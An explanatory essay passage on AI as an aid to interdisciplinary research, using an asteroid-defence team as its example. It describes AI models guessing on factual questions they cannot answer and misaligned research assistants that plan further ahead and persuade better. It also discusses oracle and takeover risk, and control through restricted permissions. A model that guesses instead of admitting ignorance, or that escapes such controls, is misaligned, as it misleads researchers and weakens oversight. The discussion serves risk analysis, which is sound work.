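The low scores for pairs from the same subfield may matter less than they seem to. Two astronomy papers can make a good astronomy project, and the models' mistake was to accept it as interdisciplinary. Anyone on the asteroid team would notice that mistake. A more serious worry is that some models approved random pairs from different disciplines. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted nearly all the right pairs but rejected only about 42% of the random ones.

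Some of the "wrong" pairs may also be good ideas that nobody has published, and a model that recognised them would score lower. Three people reviewed 70 of the random pairs from different disciplines, and Shen and colleagues estimate from their ratings that 5.8% could plausibly work. With ten wrong pairs for every right one, there would be more than one plausible wrong pair for every two right ones.

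Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did worse than the others at judging pairs from different disciplines. Shen and colleagues suggest that reasoning may hinder creativity. But several of these models were small and cheap, and the limit of 1,500 tokens (word fragments) per output may have cut some of them off. All the models tested, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind those of December 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. Shen and colleagues have published their data and a procedure for collecting newer papers, so others can test current models.

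Six of the annotators also rated 60 ideas written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a five-point scale, the abstracts averaged 3.96 for correctness and 4.13 for clarity. "Correctness" meant that an abstract really combined both papers, not that the idea was true or worth pursuing. Under the instructions, raters did not need to know the details of the original papers.

Researchers who knew the details were less impressed. Shen and colleagues sent AI-written proposals to 56 researchers whose papers had supplied the ideas, and received 80 evaluations. The proposals scored 4 or 5 for clarity in half of the evaluations, but for interest they scored 4 or 5 in only 30 and 1 or 2 in 37. The proposals differed from the 60 earlier ideas, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results do show that a proposal can be clear without interesting the people who know the work best.

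### Why errors in another field are hard to catch

An astronomer will probably notice if an LLM gets an orbital period wrong, but may have no reason to doubt its misstatement of a treaty on nuclear weapons, because an LLM can write equally fluently about both. The students who used DiscipLink had a similar problem when they rated their own outlines more generously than experts did.

How often this happens depends partly on whether a model declines to answer instead of guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on factual questions that it can't answer correctly. According to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate in November was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In late October, when Artificial Analysis published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11%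 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. More capable models do not necessarily guess less, since Carbon ranked first on the overall index but guessed more often than Argon, as Franzen (2026) also noted in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*.

A model with a rate of 59% guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer correctly, so the share of its answers that are wrong can be much lower. If it answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 30, about 18 of its 88 answers are wrong, or one in five. A model that answers only 60 correctly but guesses on 4% of the other 40 gets fewer than 3% of its answers wrong. A specialist might prefer the model that gets more questions right and correct its mistakes, but someone new to the field would often be better off with the one that rarely guesses.

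These tests use questions with known answers. They do not measure how often a model explains a concept badly or draws a misleading analogy, and those mistakes are harder to catch by looking up the answer.

### Checks for a research team

The asteroid team can start by dividing an AI-written synthesis into claims and assigning each to a member who knows the subject. If nobody on the team can check a claim, the team should consult an outside specialist or leave the claim out. When a claim connects two fields, two people should review it together. For example, an astronomer and a risk analyst should agree on what the collision probability measures before anyone multiplies it by the expected harm.

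To test a translation, the astronomer can read the AI's explanation of the security dilemma and restate it from memory, and the political scientist can check whether the restatement is accurate. Asking the same model to translate its explanation back is a weaker test, because the model may repeat its original misunderstanding.

The team can also test how often the model makes things up about the team's own topic, by having each specialist write some questions that have no answer, such as what an invented article of a real treaty requires. The test should include many questions, because a model that passes 20 out of 20 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

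To test analogies and new research ideas, the team can use the method of Shen and colleagues and mix the real suggestion with random ones. If the model recommends combining asteroid defence with a randomly chosen paper on crop genetics just as strongly, its recommendation is no evidence for the real idea. When an analogy passes this test, someone who knows the original case should list the conditions that made the lesson true there, and someone who knows the new case should check whether they hold.

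## Choosing how capable the research system should be

All this checking takes up specialists' time, and a more capable system would presumably need less of it. A funder might therefore ask why anyone should pay for a system short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The argument in Baum's 2021 article has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI could excel at interdisciplinary research.
2. It may take a long time to develop.
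3. It could pose major safety and ethical problems.
4. Less capable systems could contribute a great deal to solving societal problems without raising the concerns that come with AGI.
5. Such systems therefore have an important role.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since AGI would do every cognitive task at least as well as humans. But most humans find interdisciplinary research very hard, so an AGI that only matched them would not excel. Its advantage would have to come from reading far more and working faster than a person can.

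Baum's argument requires only one of the second and third premises to be true. If AGI is decades away, people need other tools in the meantime, even if AGI turns out to be safe. If AGI is close but dangerous, a safer alternative is still worth having. The argument fails if AGI is both near and safe, or if the less capable systems are dangerous or of little use.

On the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's website, Baum warns that advanced AGI may pose major risks even as an "oracle", an AI that can only answer questions. An oracle seems to suit research, where the product is usually an answer, and it might keep the benefits of AGI with less danger. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that Baum's article cites, concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The danger remains because people act on answers.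 If a government keeps nuclear explosives ready for asteroids because an oracle recommended it, the oracle has changed nuclear policy without controlling any weapons. The asteroid team would also struggle to spot a misleading answer, because it would consult the oracle on questions it could not answer itself.

### What counts as intermediate

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) defines medium-term AI, which he also calls "intermediate-term," as AI that falls between near-term and long-term AI. Near-term AI already exists, or developers have a clear path to building it without a major breakthrough. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence.

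Near-term AI is defined by feasibility and long-term AI by capability, so the category between them can shrink or vanish. If developers had a clear path to AGI, AGI would be both near-term and long-term. Baum noticed that this was already possible under the earliest forecasts, and he wrote that the categories would shift over time. They have since shifted, as the systems he hoped for, which would interpret texts and translate between disciplines, now exist in some form and count as near-term.

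Baum also discusses a definition by Parson and colleagues based on control. They say medium-term AI "is not self-directed or independently volitional", and people still largely decide how to develop and use it. Baum considers this reasonable, though he points out that AGI would not necessarily escape human control. The definition is useful to a builder, who can decide what a system may do without permission but cannot decide when AGI becomes feasible. However, Baum's argument relies mainly on the system being less capable, which is different from being less independent. A company can keep a very capable system under tight control, and a careless user can let a weak one run unsupervised.

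### The case for aiming at AGI

According to Baum, some projects are trying to build AGI partly because interdisciplinary research is hard for human minds. His evidence comes from *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), which identified 45 active projects. A follow-up, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), found 72 in 37 countries. More than half said they wanted to benefit humanity. Montréal AI, for example, hoped for breakthroughs that would "solve planetary-scale challenges", and DeepMind hoped AI would help with problems such as climate change and healthcare. DeepMind was among the projects that worked on safety, but most showed no activity on it.

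The follow-up survey does not show how many projects share the motive Baum describes, because it sorted their goals into categories such as "humanitarian" and "intellectualist" and had no category for interdisciplinary research. A company that wants to cure diseases may think the main obstacle is a lack of intelligence in general or of data.

In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says he expects AI to help by finding "commonalities or crossover between fields". In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he says that AGI, if developed responsibly, could help cure all diseases and develop new sources of energy. If he is right, people die in each year of delay whom AGI could have helped save, and money spent on a less capable tool might have done more good if spent on bringing AGI closer.

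This is a serious objection to Baum, but it assumes that societal problems persist mostly for lack of intelligence. Even if an AGI wrote an excellent analysis of asteroid defence, rival states might still not trust each other with the explosives. Swanson's 1986 work on fish oil also showed that finding connections between fields does not require AGI.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their "north-star goal", because discussion of it has led to controversy instead of shared aims. Funders have a practical reason to agree, since a goal like "find the papers that a specialist would name" gives them a way to measure whether a system helped the asteroid team, and "build AGI" does not.

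### How soon AGI might arrive

Baum's premise that AGI may take a long time was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum compared surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates of when AI would match humans spanned many decades. Since then, Claude Fable 5.2 has formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and GPT-6 Astra has almost mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

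Even so, AGI may not be close. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, told Wiblin (2026) in an interview recorded in July that it could easily be more than a decade away.

In mathematics and games, a computer can check whether an attempt worked. Proof-checking software rejects any invalid step, so an AI can try a huge number of wrong approaches without misleading anyone. A game's score serves the same purpose. Developers can also use these checks to train better models.

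Researchers cannot test how a nuclear stockpile for use against asteroids would affect the number of wars, because they cannot run the next century both with and without it. Even if an AI wrote its argument about deterrence as a formal proof, software could confirm only that the conclusion followed from the assumptions, not that rival states behave as assumed. Reasoning skills may carry over from mathematics to politics, but an AI's success at proving theorems does not show how well they do.

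Computers can automatically check some parts of research on a societal problem, such as orbital calculations, unit conversions and much of the code in a crop model. AI will probably improve fastest at these parts, so researchers would spend more of their time on questions of judgment.

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive should affect how funders build intermediate systems more than whether they build them. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, and a research tool takes a year to build and becomes obsolete when AGI arrives. If the chance is 5% a year, the tool will be useful for about 18 years on average, and there is a 60% chance that AGI takes more than a decade. If the chance is 50% a year, the tool will be useful for only about six months on average. Spending a second year on development would halve that useful time at 50%, but reduce it by only about one year in 18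 at 5%. Someone who takes short forecasts seriously should therefore adapt existing models quickly instead of starting a five-year project. The calculation assumes that researchers could use AGI as soon as it existed. If developers withheld it because it was dangerous, the older tool would stay useful for longer.

### Whether less capable systems are safe

Search engines like the ones Baum described in 2021 can do little except search. Many of today's research aids, such as DiscipLink and Aïra, instead run on general-purpose models that can also write software or hold a conversation. Only their instructions and the surrounding software restrict these models to research. Newer models can also act as agents, carrying out long series of steps with tools such as a web browser.

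A builder can restrict a system's abilities or its permissions. A model that cannot write working computer viruses will not write them under any instructions. If it can write them but has no internet access, safety depends on nobody turning that access on. Researchers will often want to turn it on, because an assistant that runs its own searches saves more time than one that only suggests search terms.

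Baum's *Assessing the risk of takeover catastrophe from large language models* (2025) compares the characteristics of LLMs with those an AI may need to take over the world. A builder could start from this comparison to judge which abilities matter. It is more informative than asking whether a system counts as AGI, because an AI that falls short of AGI by being poor at sociology might still be excellent at breaking into computers. The comparison needs repeating as models improve, since those of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones Baum could examine.

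Baum treats limited capability as the reason intermediate systems would be safe, but that reason weakens with every improvement. A better research assistant can plan further ahead, work longer without help and explain its conclusions more persuasively. These abilities would make a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, more dangerous. Developers whose tests miss these changes might not notice when a useful assistant becomes dangerous.

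Even a harmless research aid could make AGI arrive sooner. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* discusses "AGI profit–R&D synergy", Baum's term for when long-term AGI research earns money in the short term. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw a possible sign of this between 2017 and 2020, when the number of AGI projects in private corporations rose from 32 to 39 and the number in academic institutions fell from 21 to 15, though they said growing interest in AI generally might explain the rise. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that researchers use and invest in developing stronger ones. One team's subscription makes no real difference to them, but a government that buys access for all its universities should consider whether the purchase could speed up AGI development.

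### Whether AI should replace researchers

In *Transdisciplinary research with and for artificial intelligence*, Keil, Stein and Schneider argue that AI should enhance human abilities rather than replace them, and that competent people should review its output before any public use. They distinguish "weak" integration, which draws insights from a collection of existing knowledge, from "strong" integration, which combines different ways of representing the world into one coherent framework that produces new insights. For example, a report on asteroid defence with separate chapters on orbits and arms control would be weak integration, while a model of how one stockpile changes both the risk of an impact and the risk of war would be strong integration.

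Keil and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that AI was suited mainly to weak integration, because LLMs did best at mathematics and coding and struggled to reason in open-ended domains. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, though games give much clearer feedback than societal problems do.

Nowotny (2025), in *Bringing back friction*, makes an objection that would apply even if AI were excellent at research. She uses "artificial interdisciplinarity" in her own sense, for the fast, smooth way AI combines knowledge from different fields. Her main example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which had a well-defined goal and a public database that thousands of scientists had filled over many years. With societal problems, however, people may not even agree that a problem exists, and those with a stake in it have to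 negotiate. Nowotny fears that AI will smooth over their differences and skip the slow arguments through which people work out shared goals and resolve conflicts.

AlphaFold2 is an odd example of AI replacing this process, because Nowotny herself credits much of its success to a team of people from statistics, structural biology, computational chemistry and software engineering. The program does one job, so it could just as well illustrate what a narrow tool and a good interdisciplinary team can achieve.

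The best reply to both papers is that keeping people in charge of every step can make research worse. If a system is more accurate than the expert who supervises it, the expert will sometimes overrule a correct answer. A reviewer who can't follow an analysis may approve it anyway, which adds delay without adding safety. Some friction is also just a failure to communicate. The experimenter who never understood what the modeller wanted was not helping anyone reconsider their goals. If better research could prevent a famine, any rule that slows the research could cause people to starve.

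That reply works well for questions of fact but not for decisions about who should bear a risk. An AI might estimate the probability of war better than any political scientist, but its estimate would not settle how much extra risk of war people should accept in return for protection from asteroids, or which countries should have a say. It makes sense to let AI take over a research task once it has beaten specialists in a fair test, and to leave decisions about goals and acceptable risks to people who are accountable to those affected. Fair tests are much harder to design for societal problems, so specialists should hand over those research tasks more slowly.

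### Options for a builder or funder

In practice, a builder or funder can choose between three kinds of system:

| System | What it could do for the asteroid team | What limits the harm it can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | Find papers or simulate an impact | It has few other abilities | People have to combine the results |
| Restricted general model | Explain terms, draft a synthesis and look for contradictions between sections | Limited permissions and human review | Someone can lift the limits, and errors in unfamiliar fields are hard to notice |
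| Autonomous researcher | Choose questions, run the analysis and write the advice | The developer's safeguards and alignment training | The team may be unable to check the advice or notice misalignment |

In *Building an AI Polymath*, Ho (2026) proposes a system that falls between the first two. Existing scientific models mostly serve a single field or type of data, and Ho wants a "polymathic foundation model" that would integrate many fields and types of data. Her proposal is for the natural sciences, so the model might connect the physics of an impact to its effects on climate and crops, but people would still have to connect those effects to arms control.

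For most teams working on societal problems, a restricted general model is currently the best choice. Narrow tools leave the hardest part of the work undone, and an autonomous researcher could do the most damage in the areas where nobody can check it. If an autonomous system were misaligned, it could also do irreversible harm, which is a greater loss than wasting a grant on a disappointing narrow tool.

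The restrictions should be built into the software, because instructions are easy to change. The AI could have read-only access to the literature and be unable to send messages, spend money or alter files outside the project. The software should log every search, and a named person should approve any new permission. The team can give the AI more independence on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, such as finding errors in a crop model's code, if the AI works on an isolated computer.

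Funders can also pay for things that do not depend on a particular model, such as open bibliographies, better software for matching reviewers to manuscripts, and sets of test questions written by specialists in several fields. These will still be useful when the next model comes out, and they speed up AGI development much less than buying more access to models does.
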